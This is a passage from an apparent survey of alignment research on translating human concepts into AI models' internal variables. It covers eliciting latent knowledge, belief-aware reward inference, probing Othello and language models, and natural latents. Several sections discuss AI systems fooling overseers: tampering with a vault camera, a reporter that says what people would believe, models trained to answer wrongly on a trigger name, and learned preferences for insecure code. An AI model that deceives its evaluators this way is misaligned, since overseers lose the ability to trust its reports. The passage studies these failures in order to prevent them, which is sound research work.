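She could rank the system's actions instead of pictures. This would work only if she could calculate the consequences of each action, her model predicted them accurately, and her model could represent the actions. For example, a person in the Middle Ages could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering, because they had no concept of it.

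Watching her choices isn't enough either. Suppose her utility is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + …, with one term for the happiness of each person in the world. If a choice affects only the third person, she needs to compare only the values of f₃, so we learn nothing from her choice about the other terms. She may care about strangers on another continent without ever making a choice that shows it. A powerful AI system could affect those strangers, so it would need to know terms that her behaviour doesn't determine.

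Locating what a person values is harder when a variable in her model matches nothing in the world. Suppose she values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, so persuading her that they are would not help. But a better model of the world contains no ghosts, so her utility function has no input there. A system that uses her model will predict badly, and the things she values may be undefined in a system's own model.

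Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which functions of the variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean. Her concept of a ghost may correspond to nothing, but her concept of a tree probably corresponds to something, because any observer can learn about other trees by examining one, whatever model the observer starts from. Researchers are trying to make this idea precise by studying natural latents, which are latent variables that can be inferred from any one of several parts of the data.

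### Ghosts, incense and depression

The ghost example puzzled some readers, since if there are no ghosts, nobody has to make them happy, and a system that knew the person well could predict how her priorities would change when she found out. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied with a harder version in which people justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives by the wishes of their ancestors' ghosts. Someone who stopped believing in the ghosts would eventually find something else to live by. But she does not trust in advance that her reaction would be good, so a system that predicted and acted on that reaction might not serve her values.

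Another commenter doubted that many minds are like this. Someone who learns that ghosts aren't real still protects her family, because most of her motives never depended on ghosts. Pärnpuu's Christian, who keeps helping the poor after losing her faith, fits this view. The objection makes a total breakdown of values unlikely, but it also means a system can't rely on the reasons people give. Someone who burns incense for the ghosts may also do it because her neighbours do, or because she likes the smell. Whether she would want to keep burning it depends on which motive matters most.

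Demski's own example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition with many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI system might model every link between the symptoms and have no variable for depression. The system could then fail by convincing people that it had cured their depression, or by using the cruder human model and treating them less well than it could.

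He suggests judging the system from within the human model, by whether people have reason to believe that its estimates follow the true level of depression. Those estimates need not agree with people's own, since people already trust some estimates, such as a leading psychiatrist's, above their own. This test gives "a better model" a meaning even if depression is not a single thing. However, it depends on people's judgement of what deserves trust, so strong optimisation could select systems that only appear trustworthy.

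A reviewer of Wentworth's essay found the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent that changes its model. The reviewer's main criticism was that people don't have a fixed model but learn, so their utility function has to make sense under every hypothesis they might come to believe.

In the reviewer's sketch of how this could work, a person starts with a loose model of the things that matter to her, which leaves open much of how those things change. Every detailed hypothesis about the world comes with a map ι from its states to the states of the loose model. If r is the reward on the loose model, the reward of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). This translates in the same direction as de Blanc's method, but the maps are part of the hypotheses from the start. The sketch does not explain how to find such a map for a system already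 trained without one.

### The guarded diamond

In some cases, the system's model probably does contain the fact that people care about, and the difficulty is extracting it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem ELK, after their title, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

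"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that controls a vault with a diamond inside. A predictor takes the camera's current view and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos the second model rates highly. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or show the camera a false picture. The predictor probably has to represent this tampering somewhere in its variables to predict the video correctly.

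The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's variables and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can answer reliably only for scenes they understand, so the reporter learns from those scenes. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

The first reporter is a direct translator. Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as being in one of a few places, such as the vault or a robber's bag, while the predictor has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The translator checks the points, finds the diamond and names the place that contains it. The second reporter is a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

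| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and tapes a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A robber takes it and installs a flawless false feed | The diamond | No | Yes |

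The training data contain only scenes like the first three. Both reporters answer these correctly, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. If the people who label the scenes sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has lower training error because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know which reporter training would produce. They consider the mere possibility of getting the simulator a problem, because a planner that relied on its answers could again choose plans that fool people.

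### A penalty for complexity and its counterexample

The human simulator needs a whole human model, including the relations between its concepts and a way to reason with them, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each concept among the predictor's variables. Designers could therefore add a complexity penalty to the training error, hoping that training would produce the translator when both reporters answer equally well.

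The counterexample depends on how complex the simulator and the translator become as the predictor grows. The simulator's complexity depends on the human model, so a larger predictor doesn't change it. The translator's complexity depends on the predictor, and it can rise as the predictor's variables become less like human concepts. To take invented numbers, suppose the simulator needs 100 million bits. A translator might need 1 million bits for a predictor that represents solid objects, 10 million for one that represents molecules and 1 billion for one that represents quantum fields. The penalty favours the translator in the first two cases and the simulator in the third.

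Christiano and colleagues admit that this sequence of physical theories is unrealistic and could not grow forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside to make translation complex. Training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is there, makes the translator simpler but sets no limit on its complexity.

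Improving the training data has a similar limitation. One person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools the others, and then provide the true answers. This would expose a reporter that copies the fooled observers, but not one that reasons as well as possible within the human model, because the person who planned the tampering understood it in human terms. Such a reporter would still miss a theft that exploited physics unknown to any human. People could try to adopt the predictor's model as their own, but the best model might have no variable for a diamond, so they would again need a translation.

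The Alignment Research Center held a contest for further ideas. Some entrants proposed tests based on how much a reporter helps with predicting people, reasoning that a human simulator would help a lot. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a scrambled simulator as a counterexample. Unscrambling the simulator could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so it would look no more useful than a translator.

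The Alignment Research Center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to avoid translating the concept of a diamond at all. It proposes finding the normal reason why the diamond keeps appearing on camera and checking whether that reason applies to a new plan. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a replica that matches it atom for atom. Normally, the diamond keeps appearing because its atoms are stable under small disturbances. Here, a large disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged, so the normal reason no longer applies. The method needs a way to extract such reasons from a network. An abnormal reason can also be harmless, for example if a guard takes the diamond out, cleans it and puts it back.

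### What feedback cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the case of the two reporters as a theorem. It uses causal influence diagrams to describe training. These are networks of causes and effects that also include the system's decisions and its reward. In these diagrams, whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in 1846.

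The main example is a system that receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather, such as whether the sun was shining. The developers have the same reports but no measurement of sunshine, so the training reward can depend on the reports and the answer, but not directly on the sunshine. A system that answers from its own estimate of the sunshine may get the same reward throughout training as one that answers with what the developers would conclude from the reports.

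Friedl and colleagues call a system honest if it reports its own beliefs, and robustly capable if its behaviour stays optimal after any change in the environment. For example, if a wind gauge jams and always reads zero, a robustly capable system whose reward depends on the actual wind stops relying on the gauge. They prove that no strategy based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback in training is correct. The result also covers systems that only answer questions.

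The theorem rules out guaranteed success, but not strategies that usually succeed. It also applies only to strategies that treat all robustly capable systems alike, which excludes penalties on a reporter's internal computation and methods that read the system's variables directly. Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples challenge particular penalties on the reporter's computation, but they do not prove that every such penalty fails.

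### Correcting for what people believe

Developers can also accept that people's ratings reflect their beliefs, and try to work backwards from the ratings to the values. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is possible. They assume that the value of a piece of behaviour ξ depends on a list of features. Let λₖ(ξ) be how strongly the behaviour has feature k, and let wₖ be the weight that the person gives to the feature. The true value is

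G(ξ) = λ₁(ξ)w₁ + λ₂(ξ)w₂ + …

The person who rates an observation o may be wrong about its features. If εₖ(o) is how strongly she believes feature k to be present, her rating is

rating(o) = ε₁(o)w₁ + ε₂(o)w₂ + …

The developers know λ, ε and the ratings, and have to infer the weights. They may also know in advance that some combinations of weights are impossible.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

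| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Story 2 gives w₂ + w₄ = 1, and story 4 gives 3w₂ + 2w₄ = 4, so w₂ = 2 and w₄ = −1. The other two stories then give w₁ = −2 and w₃ = 1. Alice likes non-linear plots and scary stories, and dislikes rule-breaking and moral lessons. These four ratings are enough to predict her rating of any other story with known features.

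Without story 3, the weight on scariness could be any number unless the developers have prior knowledge that determines it. For example, if they know that a child's weight on scariness is always the opposite of her weight on moral lessons, then w₃ has to be 1, and three stories are enough.

The general condition follows from comparing two possible lists of weights. Let d be the difference between them. If

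ε₁(o)d₁ + ε₂(o)d₂ + … = 0

for every observation that the person rated, both lists fit her ratings perfectly. They may still disagree about the true value of a behaviour ξ, by λ₁(ξ)d₁ + λ₂(ξ)d₂ + …. Lang and Forré call the set of these possible disagreements the ambiguity. It vanishes if every difference that leaves the ratings unchanged also leaves all the true values unchanged. When the developers can't rule out any weights in advance, this means that the features of every behaviour must be a weighted sum of the lists of features that the person believed she saw.

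Another of their examples shows how the ambiguity can be dangerous. An evaluator rates four pieces of code, only one of which has a security flaw, and she doesn't notice it. She believes none of the code has a security flaw, so her ratings are compatible with any weight on security flaws. A system that learns from her ratings could end up with a positive weight and write insecure code on purpose.

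If the developers wrongly assume that she noticed the flaw, they will instead infer a weight of zero, because she rated the flawed code exactly as if the flaw were absent. A system with this weight would not seek out flaws, but it would not avoid them either.

Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that she does notice, removes the ambiguity, so the developers can infer the right weight even though she is still wrong about the other piece. But they have to know which flaw she noticed and which she missed. In Wentworth's example, a system would need to know that the person who ranked the worlds had not realised a genocide was taking place in one of them.

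Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting developers use a larger belief model that covers the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, so if it has none, the developers can infer the right values without knowing the true model. A larger model usually needs more data. For example, a model with 10,000 features that can vary independently needs at least 10,000 ratings if the developers have no prior knowledge about the weights.

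One practical proposal is to take the features from a large AI model. This works if the same linear map turns the AI model's features into the person's features and the model's account of her beliefs into her actual beliefs. The proposal cites research on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many separate features, as a reason to think that such maps might exist. Whether human concepts are linear functions of a network's variables is an experimental question.

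### Reading an Othello board

The board game Othello has become a standard test case. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over any enemy discs it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

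Researchers trained probes to find out whether the network tracked the board. A probe is a small model that takes a network's internal activity and predicts something about the world. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of the squares wrong at best, while nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got only about 1.7% wrong. The same nonlinear probes got about 25% wrong on an untrained network, so their low error depended on the network's training. The network seemed to encode the board nonlinearly.

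Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the nonlinear probe decoded a different board. The predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. This is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy, because it shows the network's predictions depend on the information the probe decodes.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the labels had caused the apparent nonlinearity. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each. It therefore represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. When they relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" and "empty", linear probes classified more than 99% of them correctly.

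A little algebra explains the failure with colours. For an occupied square, let u be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs". Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

q = u × p

If all four combinations of u and p are equally common, q is uncorrelated with both. The best linear guess au + bp + c is then zero in every position, although u and p together determine the colour exactly. The colour probes still did better than this on the whole board, partly because an empty square is empty for both players.

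The choice of labels would make a large difference to a reward defined on the network's code. If a designer wanted to reward black discs in the corners, a linear reward on the code would work poorly, and the designer might conclude that the network did not track colour in any usable way. But the designer could recover the colour by reading "mine" and "theirs" and multiplying by a sign for whose turn it is. Failure with one set of labels is therefore weak evidence that a concept is missing.

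A probe can also be accurate on single squares but often wrong about whole boards. If its errors are independent, a probe that gets 99% of squares right reads all 64 correctly only about 53% of the time. A planner that searched for a board with a high score could select positions where the probe was wrong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues, whose orbit study found accurate predictions without Newton's force, also fine-tuned Othello networks to output the board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but many still allowed the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that the task determines how much of the board a network uses. Boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for predicting the next move, although a player who counts discs would care about the difference.

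### How flexible a probe may be

A more flexible probe can find concepts that a linear probe misses, but we learn less about the network from its success. If a network's code represents every input differently, a lookup table could recover any property of the inputs exactly from that code. An unrestricted probe could work out the Othello board from the list of moves alone by playing through the game. If such a probe recovered the board from a network's code, that would show only that the code distinguishes lists of moves that lead to different boards.

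Interventions on the code seem to avoid this objection, because they test whether the network uses the variable the probe reads. Researchers choose an algorithm the network might be running and a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. They replace the part of the activity that stands for one variable with the same part of the network's activity on another input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, the map passes the test.

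Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is also uninformative when the map can be any function. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, some map connects any neural network to any algorithm. They demonstrated this with untrained language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The models could not do the task, but flexible maps still matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% accuracy on the intervention test.

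Researchers therefore have to limit the map's complexity, and most use linear maps. This assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, which may not be true of every concept. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade off complexity against accuracy. The same problem arises with the reporter for the guarded diamond: a very simple reporter may be unable to find the diamond in the predictor's variables, while a very complex one can contain a human model of its own.

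Comparison with an untrained network helps to separate the two cases. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the nonlinear probes failed on the untrained network, so they were not simply working out the board from the moves. This evidence covers one kind of probe on one task, and a larger probe or more training data could change the result.

### Knowledge that a language model does not express

Linear probes also find some familiar concepts in large language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of places and predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activity. For the largest model and places around the world, linear probes reached an R² of about 0.91 on places left out of the probes' training data, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Coordinates are an easy case, since people agree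 on them and can label thousands of examples. The result is only weak evidence that probes can find concepts such as well-being, because people disagree about how to label examples of them.

Reading a concept from a system's internal activity is most useful when the system's answers can't be trusted. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studied this case. The researchers trained each model on one of 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained linear probes on the model's internal activity and tested the probes on prompts that contained "Bob".

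The probes often recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong, especially in the middle layers. The model separated true from false statements better in the truthful setting than in the untruthful one, and the best method closed 89% of that gap, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. So a model can keep information about the right answer while giving a wrong one, and a linear probe can sometimes find it.

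In these experiments, the developers knew the correct answers to all the questions, including the hard ones. They could therefore check the probes, but the truth never differed from what a well-informed person would believe, so a probe that tracked such a person's beliefs would have got the same results as one that tracked the truth. To tell them apart, an experiment would need cases where the model encodes a fact that its evaluators get wrong, and an independent way to find out that the evaluators are wrong.

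## When concepts can be translated between models

A probe can find a human concept in an AI system's model only if the model's variables determine that concept. De Blanc's map between an old model and a new one was the best fit that a search could find, and four different maps fitted perfectly on the ring of identical cells. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that guarantee a translation. The main obstacle is that two models can make identical predictions with different variables.

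### Rotated variables

Suppose a greenhouse computer predicts its sensor readings from two latent variables, the temperature z₁ and the humidity z₂. Each variable counts standard deviations from its average. The two are independent and Gaussian, which means that each follows a bell curve. The probability density of a pair then depends only on z₁² + z₂², its squared distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by an angle θ leaves that distance unchanged and gives two new variables:

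u₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

u₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent and Gaussian. A second model can use them, undo the rotation in its decoder, and give every possible set of sensor readings the same probability as the first model does, so no amount of sensor data can distinguish the two models. The usual preference for small weights can't distinguish them either, because a neural network can absorb the rotation into its first layer without changing the sum of its squared weights.

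The grower wants warmth, so the true reward is z₁, and the engineers define the proxy as the model's first variable. When they install the second model, the same formula rewards u₁, whose correlation with z₁ is cos θ. If the controller raises u₁ from 0 to 2 and keeps u₂ at 0, the greenhouse changes like this:

| Angle θ | Correlation of proxy and true reward | Change in temperature | Change in humidity |
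|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | +1 | +1.73 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 180° | −1 | −2 | 0 |

At 90 degrees the controller makes the greenhouse damp instead of warm, and at 180 degrees it chills the plants.

The second model has lost no information, since z₁ can be recovered as u₁ cos θ − u₂ sin θ. Predictions alone never determine the angle θ, but engineers who knew that the reward was a weighted sum of u₁ and u₂ could find the weights from two accurately labelled examples, provided the examples did not lie on one line through the origin.

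### Nonlinear encodings

Gaussian variables are a special case because rotation leaves their distribution unchanged. Suppose instead that temperature and humidity are independent and uniform, so that the possible pairs fill a square. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's right-hand corner, u₁ has its highest value and u₂ can only be zero, so the new variables are not independent. A modeller who insists on independent variables can therefore reject every rotation except quarter turns, which only swap the variables or reverse their signs.

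Nonlinear encoders remove this protection. An encoder can stretch each uniform variable into a Gaussian one, rotate the pair by any angle, and squash the results back into uniform variables. The new variables are independent and uniform, like the old ones, but each depends on both temperature and humidity. The same method works for any independent continuous variables.

If the decoder can be any nonlinear function, recovering the underlying variables from observations requires assumptions beyond their independence. Matthes, Han and Shen (2026), in *Mechanistic Independence*, credit this general result to Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019). Without such assumptions, different training runs may encode incompatible variables.

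Researchers have found many kinds of extra data that remove the ambiguity, including the order of events in time, an additional label such as the season, several views of the same scene, and interventions. In the greenhouse, for example, an engineer could switch on a dry heater that changes only the temperature and see which combination of u₁ and u₂ changes.

Restrictions on the decoder can also help. Matthes and colleagues define variables by their effects on the observations instead of by their probabilities. Suppose one lamp lights the left half of a picture and another lights the right half. If a model has one variable per lamp, the variables affect separate sets of pixels. Rotating these variables by 45 degrees makes both of them affect every pixel. Requiring separate sets therefore rules out the rotation, even if the lamps are usually on together. Matthes and colleagues also prove results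 for overlapping sets, which matter for pictures with shadows and reflections. One of these results requires the true variables to have the sparsest pattern of links to pixels.

Even these results don't determine the order of the variables, and they determine each variable only up to an invertible change of scale. A model could still use Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, or apply an S-shaped function to each temperature. A reward that refers to "the first variable" or "the value 20" would still need labelled examples or some other connection to the world.

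### Natural latents

Several views of one scene can fix the variables within a model, and can also guarantee that a concept in one model is a function of the variables in another. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves this for two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Each models two observations, X₁ and X₂, which might be pictures of a room from opposite corners. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable Λ_A, and Bob explains them with Λ_B.

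The agents must agree on the observations, which means that both models give the same probability to every pair of values of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about everything else. Each latent must also satisfy a condition called mediation, which requires it to explain all of the connection between the two observations:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Someone who knows Λ therefore learns nothing more about one observation from seeing the other. The remaining condition, redundancy, requires that either observation alone reveal the latent:

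Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame. A natural latent is a latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. They explain that all information common to X₁ and X₂ has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ is common to both, so Λ must contain Λ′.

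In the exact case, a short argument shows that Λ determines Λ′. Given a value of Λ, the two observations are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, they are also always equal. If Λ′ could still be "hot" with probability 0.7 or "cold" with probability 0.3, two independent readings would agree only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of the time, which contradicts redundancy. Independent readings can agree every time only if each has a single possible value, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

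If Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, and therefore redundant, and Bob's latent Λ_B is a mediator, then Λ_A is a function h of Λ_B. This holds whichever mediator Bob uses. A reward r(Λ_A) can then be written as r(h(Λ_B)).

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ cannot learn more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. Other latents may still translate into Bob's model if he happens to use suitable variables, but Alice has no guarantee that he will.

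If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's. But the theorem gives no guarantee for the agent's position on the ring of identical cells, because no observation reveals which cell the agent is in.

The theorem guarantees that the function h exists, but not that anyone can find it. It also doesn't guarantee that h is continuous, so a translated reward can have the same problems as a proxy defined on a discontinuous code.

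Natural latents also don't solve the greenhouse problem automatically. If two sets of sensors each reveal both temperature and humidity, the pair (z₁, z₂) is natural, but so is the rotated pair (u₁, u₂), and the two are equivalent under the theorem. To single out temperature, the engineers need observations that share temperature and nothing else, such as readings from thermometers at opposite ends of the greenhouse. Any model that fully explains why those readings agree has to determine the temperature.

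### Temperature and a biased coin

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell mostly consider approximate ones. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any two well-separated portions of the gas give almost the same estimate of the temperature, which is approximate redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion reveal almost nothing about those in the other, which is approximate mediation. A model that describes only molecules should therefore still determine the temperature, if it explains what the two portions have in common.

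The result depends on the gas being in equilibrium. In the building with open doors and well-mixed air, the mean temperature is approximately natural over the rooms. With the doors shut and a heater in one room, the mean can't be inferred from any single room, so the guarantee no longer applies to it. Each room's own temperature is still natural over portions of the air in that room.

Wentworth and Lorell measure approximation errors in bits. The entropy of an unknown quantity is the average number of bits of uncertainty about it, so a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If Λ fails mediation by ε_m bits and Λ′ fails redundancy by at most ε_r bits for each of two observations, then the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after learning Λ is at most

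ε_m + 2ε_r

To illustrate this, Wentworth and Lorell imagine that Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes the median, or majority, result, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first majority result is approximately redundant because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about the first majority to about 0.12 bits for someone who knows the bias.

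A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of 6%, and in that case the uncertainty is about 1 bit. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits.

The average hides a large difference between cases. If someone replaces Carol's coin with a nearly fair one, the uncertainty about the majority rises from 0.058 bits to almost 1 bit. The approximate guarantee covers the situations the agents expect, but a policy that optimises a translated reward can make unusual situations common.

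### A difference of 50 bits and a difference of a million

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob predict the observations identically. In practice, two systems would agree only roughly, and small differences in prediction do not always lead to small differences in concepts. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown this in 2024 with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

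The counterexample is a communication line that carries a million bits. X₁ is the random message that goes in, and X₂ is the message that comes out. If the line works perfectly, the two messages are always equal, and the message itself is an exact natural latent. If the line is broken, the output is random noise unrelated to the input, so the natural latent is empty.

Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the line being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working. The KL divergence between their predictions is therefore about 50 bits in either direction.

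Alice can use the whole message as her latent. Under her beliefs, redundancy fails only if the line is broken, so the error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use the empty latent, with a mediation error of about the same size. Both latents are therefore very nearly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits about the message and Bob's contains none. Longer messages and more extreme beliefs can make the errors arbitrarily small and the difference between the latents arbitrarily large.

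A reward such as "the message arrives intact" would be easy to state in Alice's terms, but in Bob's usual picture of the line, no message arrives.

This limits what natural latents can guarantee about an AI system that predicts far better than people do. The system's predictions must agree with people's about the observations that define the concept, though not about the whole world. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the dangerous cases are those in which a false camera feed leads people and the system to different predictions.

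### Replies to the counterexample

Alice's and Bob's predictions may not be close in any ordinary sense. Fifty bits correspond to odds of about a quadrillion to one, so each agent considers the other's view almost impossible. The difference is small only relative to a million-bit message. The counterexample might fail under a different measure of distance. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the two predictions are intuitively very different, but want to keep the KL divergence because they hope to connect the theory with thermodynamics. A commenter proposed comparing models by whether they lead to similar actions, which would be closer to what matters for a reward.

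Another reply is to keep the divergence but choose the latents more carefully. Given any two observations, an agent can construct a latent by resampling, or drawing a new value of each observation from its distribution given the other. The new value nearly always contains the message for Alice, while for Bob it is nearly always noise, with a tiny chance of containing the message. The two resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But once the agents know a latent's value, their beliefs about the messages differ by only about 100 bits on average.

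Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for resampled latents. The bound, which they call mediocre, grows with the number of observations. They suggest applying it to a few observations at a time, which they consider enough for most uses.

*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* adds a test for concepts that should apply in several settings. Suppose an agent's predictions are a weighted mixture of several distributions, such as one for pictures of cars and one for pictures of apples. If a latent stays natural when the weights change slightly, it is also approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. Redness could pass this test because it describes both cars and apples, while a concept that applies only to cars would fail.

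If the redundancy error is ε in the mixture, it is at most ε/α in a distribution with weight α. On Alice's line, the broken case has weight 2⁻⁵⁰ and her error in the mixture is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000 bits, so her error in the broken case is at most a million bits. It reaches that limit because the output of a broken line contains no information about the message. A concept can therefore look almost perfectly natural and still be useless in a situation the agent considers extremely unlikely.

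Several commenters doubted that the behaviour in the counterexample is a fault. One imagined an experiment that decides between two rival theories of how to predict the brain's activity. The result might take only a few words to report, but researchers who read it would rightly reorganise everything they knew about the subject. Similarly, if Bob sees 60 bits arrive correctly, the odds that the line works rise to about 1,000 to 1, and he ought to start thinking in terms of messages.

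This seems right as an account of how beliefs should change, but it doesn't help a designer who has defined a reward on Bob's old variables, because it implies that a small amount of evidence can legitimately cause an ontology shift. Another commenter pointed out that people torn between two hypotheses keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than merging them, and weigh up which one applies. A reward could work the same way, with a definition for each hypothesis, if designers could list the hypotheses in advance.

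### The effect of noise

Even if two agents agree perfectly, noise limits how natural their concepts can be. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) connects natural latents with older results in information theory. In 1973, Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people can both extract with certainty from separate observations. If one person observes a fair coin flip and the other observes a copy of it, both can extract the same bit. If a random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, every combination of values becomes possible, and the information both can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to 0. The mutual information, which measures how much one observation reveals about the other on average, falls only to 0.955 bits.

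In 1975, Aaron Wyner asked for the simplest exact mediator, meaning the simplest variable that explains all of the connection between two observations. This variable usually contains more information than the observations share. If one observation is a copy of the other that is wrong 10% of the time, they share 0.531 bits of mutual information, but the simplest mediator contains 0.873 bits. An exact natural latent exists only if the extractable information, the mutual information and the information in Wyner's mediator are all equal, and even 1% noise makes them unequal.

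*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) works out how small the errors can be. It uses a weaker form of redundancy, in which the error for one observation is the amount that the other observation would add to what the first reveals about the latent. For any pair of observations and any latent, the two redundancy errors add up to

(information in Λ about both observations) − (mutual information) + (mediation error)

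A latent that explains the whole connection between two observations has no mediation error, but it must contain more than the information they share, and the excess causes redundancy error. For Gaussian observations with correlation ρ, if the two redundancy errors are equal, each is at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This bound is 0.42 bits for ρ = 0.8 and approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. So if two cameras have almost identical views, a concept that explains everything their pictures have in common can't be recovered exactly from each picture alone. If the views are identical, the error drops to zero because the picture can serve as the concept.

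With ρ = 0.8, the observations share 0.74 bits. Accepting a mediation error of 0.05 bits, which leaves a little of that shared information unexplained, reduces each redundancy error from 0.42 to 0.26 bits. When the largest of the errors is made as small as possible, it approaches about 0.21 bits as ρ approaches 1.

This also happens with non-Gaussian variables, such as rolls of a biased die. If Alice and Bob each roll the same die many times, adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information, however many times they have rolled. The total information about the bias grows with the number of rolls, so half a bit becomes a smaller share of it. For rich concepts, a fixed error of this size may be harmless.

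Under the weaker form of redundancy, a latent can also contain irrelevant noise, so the temperature of a gas combined with an unrelated coin flip still qualifies. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a noisy latent is approximately natural, a comparably good latent exists that the observations almost completely determine. They published a proof in August 2025 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was wrong. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports cases in which the error from that step is unbounded, along with numerical evidence that the conjecture is true. A new proof appeared in August 2026 in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. If this proof is correct, anyone looking for a translatable concept can concentrate on quantities that the data nearly determine.

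### Condensation

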